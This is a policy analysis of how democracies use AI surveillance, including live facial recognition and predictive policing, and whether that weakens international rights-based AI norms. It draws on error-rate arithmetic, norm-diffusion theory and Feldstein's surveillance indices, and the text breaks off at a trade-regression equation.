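# Democracies' use of AI surveillance and its effect on international AI governance norms

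## What is the dispute about?

AI surveillance is states' use of software to identify, track or score people from camera, online or administrative data. Liberal democracies ask other governments to keep it within limits drawn from human rights law, but their own police scan crowds for the faces of wanted people, and some have used software to forecast crime. Critics call this hypocrisy, and some expect it to weaken the rules that democracies want other countries to adopt.

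The case for common rules usually starts from China. *Digital Directions* (2022), a newsletter from the National Endowment for Democracy, a US foundation that supports democracy abroad, argues that Beijing is moving fast to write the rules for AI and that democracies should push back with norms of their own. *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (Olvera, 2024) calls for democracies to set clear red lines on the use of AI for social control and to back them with export controls. *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Norms* (Wright, 2020) describes a contest over global standards, with fragile democracies such as Hungary, Poland and Kenya caught in the middle. Wright does not treat surveillance as bad in itself, and gives the example of nineteenth-century Britain, which greatly expanded its inspection of factories, food and infectious disease while its parliament became more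 democratic.

The charge of hypocrisy comes largely from people who want the same limits. In *EU governments' hypocrisy is on full display over dangerous police AI*, the digital-rights campaigner Ella Jakubowska (2023) told European governments to act on their stated principles and accept reasonable rules for state uses of AI. Steven Feldstein, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more cautious. He argues that democracies deploy these systems but do not inevitably abuse them, and that the quality of a country's governance matters most. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "use", which covers everything from a passport gate to a camera van on a shopping street.

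### How software matches a face

A camera needs software to recognise a face. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2022 on the use of facial recognition technology* (2022), which the EU's board of privacy regulators wrote for lawmakers and police, describe two steps. The software first turns the image of a face into a template, a numerical representation of its distinctive features. It then compares that template with one or more others. The comparison always produces an estimate, expressed as a similarity score, and the system reports a possible match if the score passes a threshold that the developer or user has chosen.

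The operator of a live facial recognition system sets the threshold for a match. At a lower threshold, the system finds more of the people police want but also flags more strangers, and raising the threshold does the reverse. For this reason, OSAC's *Framework for Implementing Passive Live Facial Recognition* (2024), guidance from a US forensic-standards organisation, rejects any single accuracy figure and calls for two rates: the share of watchlisted passers-by whom the system catches, and the share of everyone else whom it wrongly flags.

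What police compare the template with matters as much as the score. One-to-one verification checks one face against one stored template, as when a traveller's face has to match their passport. The EU's AI Act excludes this from its category of remote biometric identification. According to *Recital 17* of the Act, this is because verification probably has a minor impact on rights, whereas remote systems may process the faces of large numbers of people who have done nothing to take part.

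Police use retrospective facial recognition after an event. They compare a still from a security camera, a phone or social media with a database of known faces. In Britain that database holds more than 16.5 million facial records, according to an April 2026 briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The software lists the most similar images and an operator checks them, so the investigator receives candidates to follow up.

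In live facial recognition, police load a watchlist, point a camera at a street or concourse, and compare every passing face with the list. After an alert, an officer compares the image with the person and decides whether to approach. British systems delete the biometric data of people who trigger no alert. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) records a six-hour deployment on Ilford High Street in January, with 16,843 entries on the watchlist and a match threshold of 0.64. The cameras scanned an estimated 18,285 faces and produced 12 alerts, all of which officers confirmed as correct. Police made seven arrests.

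*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act calls live recognition "real-time" remote biometric identification. The term includes identification after a short delay, so that police cannot avoid the rule by waiting a moment. All other remote identification, including retrospective searches, is "post-remote". British police forces also have a method between the two, operator-initiated recognition, in which an officer photographs someone with a phone app to identify them.

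### A hypothetical crowd of 100,000

If 100,000 people walk past a live system that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of those not on its watchlist, it will produce about 10 false alerts. Whether that result is good or bad depends on how many wanted people were in the crowd. Suppose also that the system catches 70% of them, a figure OSAC uses purely for illustration.

| Wanted people who pass (hypothetical) | Correct alerts expected | False alerts expected | Share of alerts that are wrong |
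|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | about 10 | about 13% |
| 10 | 7 | about 10 | about 59% |
| 1 | 0.7 | about 10 | about 93% |
| 0 | 0 | about 10 | 100% |

The software is the same in every row. If *N* people pass and *w* of them are wanted, the system catches a share *t* of the wanted people and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest. The share of alerts that are wrong is then *f*(*N* − *w*) divided by *f*(*N* − *w*) + *tw*. When *w* is small relative to *N*, false alerts can outnumber correct ones even in a very good system.

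Police forces report false-alert rates far below 1 in 10,000. POST cites Metropolitan Police figures for 2024–25 showing 2,077 alerts, of which 10 were false. That is 0.0003% of faces scanned, or roughly 1 in 300,000. In *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, the Western Australia Police Force reported scanning 1,380,882 faces in a trial that ended in October 2026. Of the 292 alerts, 9 (3%) were wrong, or about 1 error in 153,000 faces. The campaign group Big Brother Watch reported in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) that British Transport Police had scanned more than 330,000 faces by June 2026. The only alert was false, so the false-alert rate was about as low as the Metropolitan Police's even though the system had made no correct matches.

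Both sides can therefore mislead with a true number. A force that advertises a false-alert rate of 0.0003% leaves out the share of alerts that were wrong. Campaigners can err in the other direction. Electronic Frontiers Australia worked an example with a false-alert rate of 0.1%, about 150 times what the Western Australian trial recorded. The police figures also don't show how many wanted people walked past unnoticed, which nobody knows. OSAC recommends estimating this by adding volunteers to the watchlist and sending them through the crowd. An average rate can also hide which groups are misidentified most often. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten people in the Metropolitan Police's false alerts were black. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

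### Forecasting crime from police records

Predictive policing uses past data to forecast where crime will occur or who will commit it. Chicago's "heat list" focused on people. In late 2013, a police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no violent record, unannounced to warn him against committing further crimes. McDaniel was one of about 400 people whom the department's analysis had linked to possible future violence, as Lum and Isaac recount in *To predict and serve?* (2016).

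Place-based systems rank locations instead. The best-documented one, from the American company PredPol, adapts a model of earthquakes and their aftershocks. It divides a city into cells and gives each cell *n* an expected rate of crime at time *t*:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μₙ is the cell's background rate, and the sum runs over every earlier recorded crime in the cell, at times tᵢ. θ sets how much each crime raises the forecast, and ω sets how quickly that effect fades. Police then patrol the cells with the highest forecast rates.

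The weakness of these forecasts is that they rely on recorded crime. Police find more crime where they look for it, and if their finds go back into the model, the forecast sends them to the same streets again. Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. Police there had made about 200 times more drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere, although survey-based estimates spread drug use fairly evenly across the city. The algorithm would have targeted black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents. When the researchers assumed that each targeted patrol would turn up 20% more crime and fed those extra crimes back in, the forecasts grew steadily more concentrated on the places already flagged. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved mathematically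 why such a loop occurs.

Those results come from a simulation and a proof, and the 20% was an assumption. Evidence from actual patrols is more reassuring, within limits. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions. Each day officers received a map of twenty target boxes drawn by either the algorithm or a police analyst, chosen at random. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Arrests inside the algorithm's boxes roughly doubled, but so much more crime occurred there that arrests per crime were about the same or lower.

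Two of the three researchers had co-founded PredPol, which is a reason for some care, though they openly acknowledge what the trial leaves unresolved. The trial compared the model with human analysts, so it cannot show that either method was fair, and it counted arrests but not stops and searches. Most importantly, the model used burglaries and vehicle crimes, which victims mostly report themselves, while the Oakland simulation used drug offences, which police mostly discover. Brantingham and colleagues accept that pessimism may be warranted where forecasts draw on arrests or personal information. The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, and a rule that treated all predictive policing alike would not account for the difference in their data.

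### Norms, treaties and the three-part test

A norm is a shared standard of what states ought to do, whether or not it is legally binding. States can write norms into treaties, non-binding declarations or legislation. A treaty is a written agreement under international law that binds the states that consent to it, usually by ratification. A non-binding declaration records a political commitment, so a government that ignores one may damage its reputation but breaks no legal obligation under that text. The EU's AI Act is legislation that binds within the Union and that other countries may copy or disregard. "Breaking the rules" can therefore mean violating a norm without violating any law.

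Rights-based AI norms allow states to use AI only in ways that respect human rights, and most rely on a three-part test of legality, necessity and proportionality. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines show what each part requires of police in the EU.

Legality means that a law must authorise the measure, in terms clear enough for people to foresee when police may use it. Specialists disagree about what meets this requirement. OSAC suggests that existing laws, taken together, can suffice for live facial recognition. The EDPB holds that a national law that merely copies the general clause of the EU's police data directive would be too imprecise.

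To be necessary, a measure must be more than useful. For biometric data, the European Data Protection Board interprets "necessary" as "indispensable". A worthy aim, such as fighting serious crime, does not justify a measure by itself.

Judging proportionality means weighing a measure's benefit against its intrusion, which is greater when the measure covers everyone. The Western Australian trial led to 122 arrests, one for every 11,300 faces scanned. People who accept these figures can still disagree about whether the arrests justified the scanning.

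The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) regards processing biometric data as a serious interference with rights in itself, whatever the outcome of the match, so a low error rate does not settle the dispute. Its final guidelines kept necessity and proportionality as conditions (EDPB, 2023). Police forces now use the same terms. In Western Australia, a senior officer had to consider whether each deployment was necessary and proportionate before approving it. Much of the argument is therefore about who applies the test and how strictly.

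### Wrong, inconsistent or influential?

Critics of police use of AI in democracies often combine three claims, each of which can be true without the others: that the practice is wrong, that it contradicts what democracies ask of other states, and that it changes what other states do.

Whether a deployment is wrong depends on its effects and on whether it passes the rights test. Feldstein's point about governance, the error rates and the Los Angeles trial are all relevant to that question.

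Judging whether a government is inconsistent requires a different comparison, between its conduct and the text it promotes. A government that urges others to pass a specific law before using live facial recognition, while its own police rely on general powers, is inconsistent even if those police catch only murderers and never misidentify anyone. A government that promotes no rules can abuse its citizens without being hypocritical. The exemptions in a rule matter as much as its main requirement. If the text permits police use with safeguards, police who follow those safeguards do not breach it, however much campaigners dislike the practice.

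Influence is the hardest of the three to establish, because it requires estimating what another government would have done if democracies had not used AI surveillance. Governments have their own reasons to buy cameras, and one worried about protests may give little thought to what police do in London. Olvera reports that countries are more likely to acquire AI surveillance after domestic unrest, and also appear more likely to import it after their democratic institutions have weakened.

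The international dispute is about whether democracies are inconsistent on AI surveillance and whether their conduct influences international norms. Researchers can check for inconsistency directly by reading the rules and looking at police practice. On influence, they have measured purchases of AI surveillance and some of their effects, but most of the causal evidence on hypocrisy comes from other human rights issues, so applying it to facial recognition or crime forecasting is an inference.

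## How could surveillance at home weaken rules abroad?

Police use of AI in a democracy can affect rules abroad only if it changes what other governments do, or what the democracy's own negotiators ask for. The main theories of how this might happen come from research on women's suffrage, landmines, whaling, torture and computer hacking, not on AI surveillance.

### How a norm spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, describe a three-stage "life cycle" of norms. Campaigners first persuade a few governments to adopt a new standard. If enough governments adopt it, the norm reaches a tipping point and spreads quickly, because governments imitate one another and want to look legitimate. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it. Many norms never get past the first stage.

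Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively suggest that norms rarely reach a tipping point before a third of states adopt them, which today would mean 65 of the UN's 193 members. Women's suffrage took 82 years, from the Seneca Falls Convention of 1848 to 1930, to spread to twenty states, about a third of those that then existed. Some 48 more adopted it in the next twenty years. Before 1930 no country had given women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but afterwards some did so without such pressure.

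Finnemore and Sikkink call some states "critical" to a norm, either because it achieves little without them or because they have moral stature. Countries that make or use landmines are critical to a landmine ban for the first reason, and South Africa under Nelson Mandela was critical for the second. Democracies that use and sell AI surveillance are critical in the practical sense, and they would like to have moral influence too. The model also implies that hypocrisy should do most harm early on, while the states promoting a norm still depend on persuasion.

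### Audiences stop believing the promoter

A norm promoter is credible when its audience believes that it means what it says and would apply the norm to itself. If a government urges others to limit live facial recognition, and they learn that its own police use it on shopping streets, they may conclude that the rule is meant only for other countries and decline to adopt it.

Finnemore (2008), in *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, argues that even a dominant state needs legitimacy to use its power effectively, and that only others can grant it. Unrestrained hypocrisy undermines that legitimacy. She adds that judicious hypocrisy can help a government combine its ideals with its interests, so the damage depends on how far the hypocrisy goes.

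How much trust a government loses may also depend on secrecy. Finnemore thinks people despise hypocrites for pretending to be better than they are. But the Metropolitan Police publishes the size of its watchlists and the number of faces it scans. A government that openly defends such a practice may still be applying a double standard, but it is hiding much less, and should lose less trust than one whose surveillance a leak exposes.

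Governments also reject criticism for reasons unrelated to hypocrisy. The political scientist Rochelle Terman studied the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members comment on one another's human rights records. She said on a University of Chicago podcast that states accepted recommendations from geopolitical friends more often than substantively identical ones from other countries. A refusal by an unfriendly government is therefore weak evidence of lost credibility. A better test would take governments with similar ties to the country promoting a rule and compare those that knew about its police practice with those that did not. If both groups were equally willing to adopt the rule, lost credibility would not explain the refusals.

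### Criticised governments gain an excuse

Henry Farrell and Martha Finnemore described this route in "The End of Hypocrisy", an essay on the leaks by Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden. Farrell (2013) posted the essay in *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)*. Before Snowden's leak, Farrell and Finnemore write, Chinese officials knew that the United States was hacking Chinese computers but avoided saying so, to protect relations. Once the documents gave public proof, silence would have looked weak, and a Chinese defence ministry spokesperson accused Washington of hypocrisy about internet security.

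Farrell and Finnemore also said that Washington had been forced to abandon its campaign to shame Chinese hackers. That was premature, because in May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies. Daniel Drezner, another scholar of international relations, also thinks they exaggerated the damage. He points out in *Hypocrisy and Cynicism in World Politics* that American politicians can admit past mistakes and promise to do better, and that foreigners notice when the American public disapproves.

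Whataboutism is answering criticism by pointing to the critic's own conduct. It matters for policy only if it makes repression easier. If a government would have installed the same cameras anyway, the excuse has gained it little beyond a debating point. Stronger evidence of an effect would be that other countries softened their criticism after hearing the excuse, or that the criticised government then became more repressive than it otherwise would have.

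Third countries do sometimes take criticism of the West seriously. Drezner cites interviews by Daniel Hamilton and Angela Stent in seven countries that had declined to take sides over Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Interviewees said their publics were receptive to Russian accounts blaming the West. But they also complained that the West neglected debt, food and health, so it is hard to say how much of the resentment came from hypocrisy.

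### Other states copy the practice

A government that sees police in a respected democracy scanning crowds may decide that a respectable state can do this. Finnemore and Sikkink describe imitation as one way norms spread, but states that copy others to fit in could also spread a practice that undermines a norm.

A government copies a democracy if it would not have bought a surveillance system without that democracy's example. A government that is making excuses would have bought the system anyway, for its own reasons, and mentions London or New York only when challenged.

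It is hard to prove that a country adopted AI surveillance because a democracy did. Two countries may buy similar cameras because prices have fallen or because the same supplier approached both. Olvera's finding that countries are more likely to acquire AI surveillance after domestic unrest also suggests domestic motives. The evidence for copying would be stronger if ministers or procurement documents cited a democracy's deployment before purchases that unrest, price and supplier could not explain.

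The effect also depends on how much a government copies. If it adopted the whole British system, including deletion of biometric data when there is no match and an officer's check before every stop, it would import some of the norm along with the cameras. Buying the cameras without the safeguards would weaken the rules most.

### Democracies weaken the rules while drafting them

An international rule can lose much of its force while it is still being negotiated. An interior ministry that wants to protect what its police already do may ask its negotiators for an exemption, which then applies to every government that signs. Because the police then comply with the rule as written, critics cannot point to a violation, and no one need feel deceived.

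When great powers drafted the Genocide Convention, they tried to make sure that their own practices would not count as genocide, according to *Limitations of hypocrisy as a strategy of critique in international politics* (Millar, 2024). The Soviet Union, for example, worked to keep political groups off the list of possible victims.

Researchers can check this route more directly than the others because drafts from the negotiations survive. The best evidence would be a strict early draft, an objection from a ministry responsible for police, and a final exemption that fits existing police methods. An exemption alone is weaker evidence, because negotiators may have accepted it to attract more signatories or at another delegation's insistence.

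### Commercial interests discourage strict rules

Police contracts at home give surveillance companies income and a customer they can cite to foreign buyers. This helps them export more, so the companies and the trade ministries that support them have more to lose from strict rules.

The history of whaling offers some support. *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2013) recounts that the International Whaling Commission's founding convention called for conserving whale stocks, but industry interests kept the commission's catch quotas too high. The commission agreed to suspend commercial whaling only in 1982, when most large-scale Antarctic whaling had already become unprofitable.

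Profits may delay a strict rule, but they are a poor guide to who will oppose it in the end. Support for whaling grew in Japan, Norway and Iceland during the 1990s, although the industry no longer had much economic importance there. France and Britain both produced landmines but still backed the ban on them in 1997.

For AI surveillance, good evidence would be lobbying by exporters followed by changes to the text of a rule. Researchers would also need to show that police use at home made a difference, since a company that sold only to foreign governments would have the same reason to lobby.

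### When a violation strengthens a norm

Violating a norm can also draw attention to it and make it stronger. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann explain when to expect this by distinguishing two kinds of norm contestation, or open dispute about a norm. People may dispute a norm's application, which covers whether it applies to a case and what it then requires, or they may dispute its validity by denying that it should bind anyone. Disputes about application are routine and usually make a norm clearer, whereas disputes about validity tend to weaken it.

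One of their examples is the "responsibility to protect", the principle that other countries should step in when a state fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. When Myanmar's junta refused foreign aid after a cyclone in 2008, the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, invoked the principle. Other governments disagreed, and the dispute made the principle more precise by clarifying that it does not generally cover natural disasters.

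A violation can have the same effect if the violator pleads an exception or other states condemn it, because both responses treat the rule as binding. Finnemore and Sikkink note that the United States took trouble to explain why it still needed landmines in Korea, which it would not have done without a norm against them. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann apply this reasoning even to American violations of the ban on torture. But they consider a norm to be eroding when violations become widespread and people no longer describe them as violations.

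Disputes over whaling seriously weakened the validity of the ban on commercial hunting, although Deitelhoff and Zimmermann had found no dramatic rise in violations by 2013. At first governments argued over exemptions for science and for indigenous hunters. By the 1990s several were rejecting the ban itself and accusing the United States of hypocrisy for eating so much meat and doing so little about climate change. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann attribute the shift mainly to aggressive campaigning by the ban's supporters and the lack of any body that could settle disputes. The hypocrisy charge added to a quarrel that had other causes. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

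Later comparisons also point to causes other than hypocrisy. In *International Norm Disputes*, Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023) compared six norms. In the four modern cases, whether governments came to dispute a norm's validity depended on how fair they thought the institutions' procedures were. In *Contestation from Within*, Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff (2024) found that African states' objections to the duty to prosecute, as applied by the International Criminal Court, spread to other parts of international criminal justice, while American objections to the torture ban did not spread. They attribute the difference largely to the steeper hierarchy around the court. Hierarchy and hypocrisy can overlap, since a powerful state may be able to exempt itself from rules it enforces on others.

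Wiener (2017) argues in *A Theory of Contestation* that norms need regular challenge to be legitimate, and that everyone affected should be able to take part. If she is right, a government that had no say in drafting an AI rule has grounds to object to it even if European police behave perfectly. This matters for undecided states, which are committed neither to the rights-based approach nor to China's.

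The language police use about AI surveillance is mildly encouraging. When they ask whether a deployment is necessary and proportionate, as in Western Australia, they accept the rights test as valid and leave only its application open to dispute. But a force could use this language and still find every deployment proportionate, in which case the rule would prevent nothing. Better evidence that the rule limits police would be cases in which a court, a regulator or a police commander stopped a deployment because it failed the test.

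### When a government no longer wants the norm

A government may stop promoting a norm because it has changed its mind. From outside, this can look like lost credibility because the norm loses ground either way, but a government that has only lost credibility keeps promoting the norm while others refuse to follow it. The US withdrawal from the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online, raises the question of which explanation applies.

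In their 2017 essay *Trump's No Hypocrite*, Farrell and Finnemore wrote that a government dropping the pretence was bad news for the international order. A year later they argued that hypocrisy had once helped American power run smoothly.

Researchers could distinguish lost credibility from lost interest by counting how often a government proposes or funds rights-based rules and how often other governments agree. If the proposals continue but agreement falls among comparable countries, lost credibility is the better explanation. If the proposals stop first, the government has probably lost interest.

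Surveillance at home may make a government less willing to promote limits abroad. Police who come to rely on facial recognition give their government a reason to stop wanting limits on it, and a government tired of being called a hypocrite may drop its promise to support them. But a rule can still gain support after losing a promoter. The United States at first supported a ban on landmines and then refused to join the treaty, yet support grew from 60 states in May 1997 to 124 that December.

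### Does exposing hypocrisy produce reform?

Much campaigning assumes that a government caught breaking its own rule will start to follow it. Farrell and Finnemore concluded that American policy and rhetoric would have to move closer together, and hoped that policy would change to match the rhetoric. A reader commenting on Farrell's post replied that Washington might instead start advocating what it already practised. Farrell conceded that the published version sounded more hopeful than he probably was.

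Millar accepts that shaming sometimes improves a government's conduct, though she says the evidence is mixed. She objects to what the charge of hypocrisy leaves out, including that anyone who makes it implicitly endorses the principle at stake. When an Iranian spokesperson told Joe Biden in 2022 to consider America's own human rights record, he was appealing to a standard that Iran had previously opposed. The charge therefore suits people who want existing rules applied properly, such as Jakubowska, much better than people who reject the rules.

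A charge of hypocrisy also turns attention from the harm to the character of the accused. Millar's example is a 1954 letter to the *New York Times* that attacked the Soviet Union for ratifying the Genocide Convention while persecuting its own peoples. The writer's immediate complaint was about the ratification, a step the United States did not take until 1988. A democracy accused of hypocrisy over facial recognition could likewise respond by withdrawing its support for international limits. That would make it consistent without helping the people its cameras scan, so campaigners who object to the scanning have to argue that the scanning itself is wrong.

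Some scholars would rather tolerate hypocrisy than attack it. Millar cites Stephen Krasner, who argues that the modern state system depends on a principle of sovereignty that states constantly violate, and George Lawson and Ayşe Zarakol, who warn that attacks on liberal hypocrisy may help build openly hierarchical orders. If a government still professes a rule, its opponents can at least quote that rule. Millar replies that the people asked to tolerate the hypocrisy are often the ones it hurts.

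Hypocrisy seems easiest to defend where a court, a parliament or a free press can hold the government to its words. These checks are much stronger in most democracies' domestic politics than under a non-binding international declaration, so the same hypocrisy may help campaigners at home but make diplomats' work harder abroad.

### What each explanation predicts

Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they predict different things.

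| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Audiences stop believing the promoter | Governments that learn of its police use become less willing to adopt its rules than similar governments that do not | Both groups are equally willing, or never trusted the promoter |
| Criticised governments gain an excuse | Other states soften their criticism, or the accused government goes further than it otherwise would | Officials repeat the excuse, but nobody changes policy |
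| Other states copy the practice | Buyers cite a democracy's example, and unrest, price and supplier do not explain the purchase | States buy at the same rate whatever democracies do |
| Democracies weaken the rules while drafting them | Drafts soften after police objections, and the exemptions fit existing police methods | The exemptions came first, or other delegations demanded them |
| Commercial interests discourage strict rules | Texts weaken after lobbying by companies that also supply police at home | Exporting states back strict rules as often as others do |
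| A violation strengthens the norm | Other states condemn it, the rule becomes more precise and compliance improves | Violations spread and people stop calling them violations |
| The promoter no longer wants the norm | Its proposals and funding fall before other governments' willingness does | It keeps asking, and comparable governments increasingly refuse |

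## How many democracies use AI surveillance, and who supplies it?

Of the 97 governments known to use AI surveillance, 52 are democracies, according to Feldstein's *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (2022). Autocracies and weak democracies buy more AI surveillance than their lower overall imports of advanced technology would suggest, and a larger share of it comes from China. The evidence is mostly news reports and company announcements, which are patchy and rarely explain why a government bought a system.

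### Feldstein's 2019 index

*The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2019) was one of the first attempts to count the countries using AI surveillance. Feldstein, one full-time researcher and some volunteers searched public sources on 176 countries for three kinds of system: facial recognition, "smart policing" (which includes predictive policing), and "safe city" platforms that connect cameras and sensors to a command centre. They accepted blog posts and similar sources only when several other sources backed them up. They found that at least 75 countries (43%) used one or more of these systems. Facial recognition was the most common, used in 64 countries.

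To compare types of government, Feldstein averaged three democracy ratings on a ten-point scale. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *AI Global Surveillance Technology*, a web page about the index, liberal democracies averaged at least 8 and closed autocracies less than 2.5. Both middle groups hold elections, but elections in electoral autocracies are much less free. Feldstein gave the results as percentages, but the underlying numbers can be worked out from his list of users.

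| Type of government | Countries assessed | Known users | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracies | 39 | 20 | 51% |
| Electoral democracies | 61 | 25 | 41% |
| Electoral autocracies | 49 | 20 | 41% |
| Closed autocracies | 27 | 10 | 37% |

Liberal democracies were the most likely to use AI surveillance, but evidence of its use in four more closed autocracies would have erased their lead by raising that group's share to 14 of 27, or 52%. Feldstein left out Azerbaijan, Belarus, Turkmenistan and several other countries because he had only circumstantial evidence about them. Across both democratic groups, 45% of countries used AI surveillance, compared with 39% of autocracies. Feldstein also counted Hong Kong, Morocco and Singapore as democracies, which many people would not.

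### What a yes-or-no count hides

Feldstein recorded whether a country had AI surveillance, not how much, because he thought there was too little information to score countries without introducing his own bias. As a result, Taiwan, where he found one type of system, counts the same as China, whose police in Xinjiang combine camera footage with checkpoint scans, bank records and health records. Britain would count once whether one police force used live facial recognition or all of them did. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using it, according to POST.

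Feldstein did not separate lawful from unlawful surveillance either. A country counts as a user whether its camera network finds stolen cars or tracks opposition politicians. The 51% figure therefore shows that AI surveillance is common in liberal democracies, but not how many of them would fail the test of legality, necessity and proportionality.

Wealth may explain much of the democracies' lead. Of the 50 countries with the largest military budgets, 40 (80%) had AI surveillance, compared with 35 (28%) of the other 126. This gap is far wider than any between types of government, and Feldstein concluded that military spending was the better predictor. Countries with large military budgets tend to have more money, more technical capacity and particular threats to worry about. In sub-Saharan Africa, where internet access was poor, fewer than a quarter of countries had AI surveillance. A fairer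 comparison would match democracies with autocracies of similar income.

The count also depends on what becomes public. Journalists in a closed autocracy may be unable to report on a surveillance contract, while Huawei, the Chinese technology company, has reason to advertise it. Democracies can be secretive too. AlgorithmWatch's *At least 11 police forces use face recognition in the EU* reports that Finnish and Croatian police treated their suppliers' names as classified, and that a Lithuanian police spokesperson would not say whether the force used the technology. None of the three countries is on Feldstein's 2019 list.

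Finally, some systems do much less in practice than on paper. In Thailand, a technology expert told Feldstein that the "smart city" in Phuket had turned out to be free Wi-Fi for tourists. Lahore installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, but crime in the surrounding province of Punjab stayed level or rose over the next several years. Feldstein's interviewees in the Philippines described their government's Chinese equipment as largely "security theater". Cameras that fail to reduce crime can still do harm by intimidating people.

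### Later counts

Feldstein (2022), in *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*, raised the number of countries using AI surveillance to 97 of 179, or 54%. Facial recognition in public places had spread to 78 countries and smart policing to 69. He also added a category for social media monitoring, which he found in 38 countries. The index excludes airport passport gates and cameras in private businesses, so these routine uses of face matching do not inflate the total.

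Some of the countries behind the rise from 75 to 97 may not be new buyers. They may have had systems in 2019 that nobody had documented, or they may have been counted only because the definition was widened.

Democracies' share of users fell from 60% to 54% between the two editions, partly because Feldstein changed how he classified governments. In 2022 he adopted the categories of V-Dem, a research project that rates democracies. He therefore reclassified India, Malaysia, the Philippines, Serbia, Singapore and Ivory Coast from democracies to electoral autocracies.

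Democracies were still somewhat more likely than autocracies to use AI surveillance. About 59% of democracies and 49% of autocracies had it in 2022, based on the Carnegie Endowment's (2026) world totals of 88 democracies and 91 autocracies. These percentages are approximate because the totals come from a later year.

Feldstein also looked at 67 "swing states", meaning weak democracies and regimes that mix democratic and autocratic features, and found AI surveillance in 44 of them, about two-thirds. These states only partly overlap with those undecided in the debate over AI rules, because Feldstein chose them mainly by how democratic they were at home, and a weak democracy may already have a firm position on international rules.

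The 2022 edition seems to be the latest count by type of government, and newer work measures other things. In 2026 the security company Recorded Future assessed 193 countries and found a high or very high risk from state digital surveillance in 31, according to VPNCentral's *AI Surveillance and Biometric Databases Expand Government Monitoring Risks Worldwide*. The rating combines technical capability, past abuse and the strength of independent oversight, so a democracy with many cameras and strong courts could still receive a favorable rating.

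In March 2026, researchers at the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, examined 11 African countries with Chinese-supplied systems. Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks* lists the countries. All but Mozambique and Senegal were already in Feldstein's 2019 index.

### Who supplies the systems?

Chinese companies are the largest suppliers. In 2019 Feldstein found Chinese technology in 63 of the 75 countries using AI surveillance and American technology in 32, so at least 20 had both. Huawei alone supplied at least 50 countries. Japan's NEC, the largest supplier from outside China, supplied 14, and IBM supplied 11.

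Feldstein also reported a rapid rise in Chinese sales. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, had found Chinese AI surveillance in 18 of the 65 countries it assessed for 2017–18. About a year later, Feldstein found it in 47 of the same 65. Some of the increase is probably due to Feldstein searching more thoroughly.

Governments often buy from several countries on purpose. At the time of the 2019 index, Saudi Arabia had safe-city technology from Huawei, facial recognition cameras from NEC and mass surveillance systems from the British arms manufacturer BAE. Thai officials told Feldstein that they tried not to depend too much on any one foreign power. Democracies also buy from China. Marseille partnered with the Chinese company ZTE in 2016 to build a surveillance network with nearly a thousand cameras. American and European companies have also sold surveillance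 tools to China.

Many buyers can choose between suppliers, so it is hard to know what would happen if one supplier withdrew. Some buyers would switch to another, but Feldstein thought that others, such as Kenya, Laos and Uzbekistan, might not have obtained the technology without the cheap loans that came with Chinese offers.

### How economists traced the trade

Feldstein's index gives no purchase dates, so it cannot show whether sales followed events such as protests or elections. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, provides a dated record of international deals from 2008 to 2021. The April 2025 version explains how they built it.

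A program collected the text of each of the 1,300 sources in Feldstein's bibliography, and language-processing software picked out the exporting country, the importing country, the company and the year. At least one research assistant then checked each entry. Only 313 of the sources described an international deal.

Next they searched the website of every company in Feldstein's report, along with news coverage of those companies. They processed the 15,351 additional sources in the same way, which brought the total to 1,377 deals. To see how many deals the software was missing, they read all 206 sources about Google that it had rejected and found two that described deals.

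Feldstein had been studying state surveillance, so his list of companies might not have represented the whole industry. The economists therefore took all 2,878 surveillance AI companies in Capital IQ, a financial database, and repeated the search for those not on his list. They found 1,636 deals from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing countries. China supplied 250 and the United States 215. More than 70% of the deals came from other exporters, including Germany, which was second only to China in smart-city deals.

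"Deal" is a loose category that includes both a Huawei safe-city project in Laos and a contract for the German company Bosch to equip the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao. Some buyers were private companies, which the economists kept in the data because such firms often work for governments. They knew the price of only about 5% of deals, and the median was roughly $22 million both for China and for other countries.

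The data also cover only trade between countries. If an American police department buys software from an American company, the purchase does not appear. Countries with large domestic surveillance industries may therefore use much more of the technology than they import.

### China's advantage in surveillance AI

China exports a great deal of everything, so a large number of surveillance deals might mean little. Beraja and colleagues dealt with this by comparing surveillance AI with 16 categories of other advanced goods, such as robotic and genomic products. For each pair of countries, they recorded whether any trade took place in each category, and then estimated this equation:

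trade = β₀ + β₁(China) + β₂(AI) + β₃(China × AI) + controls

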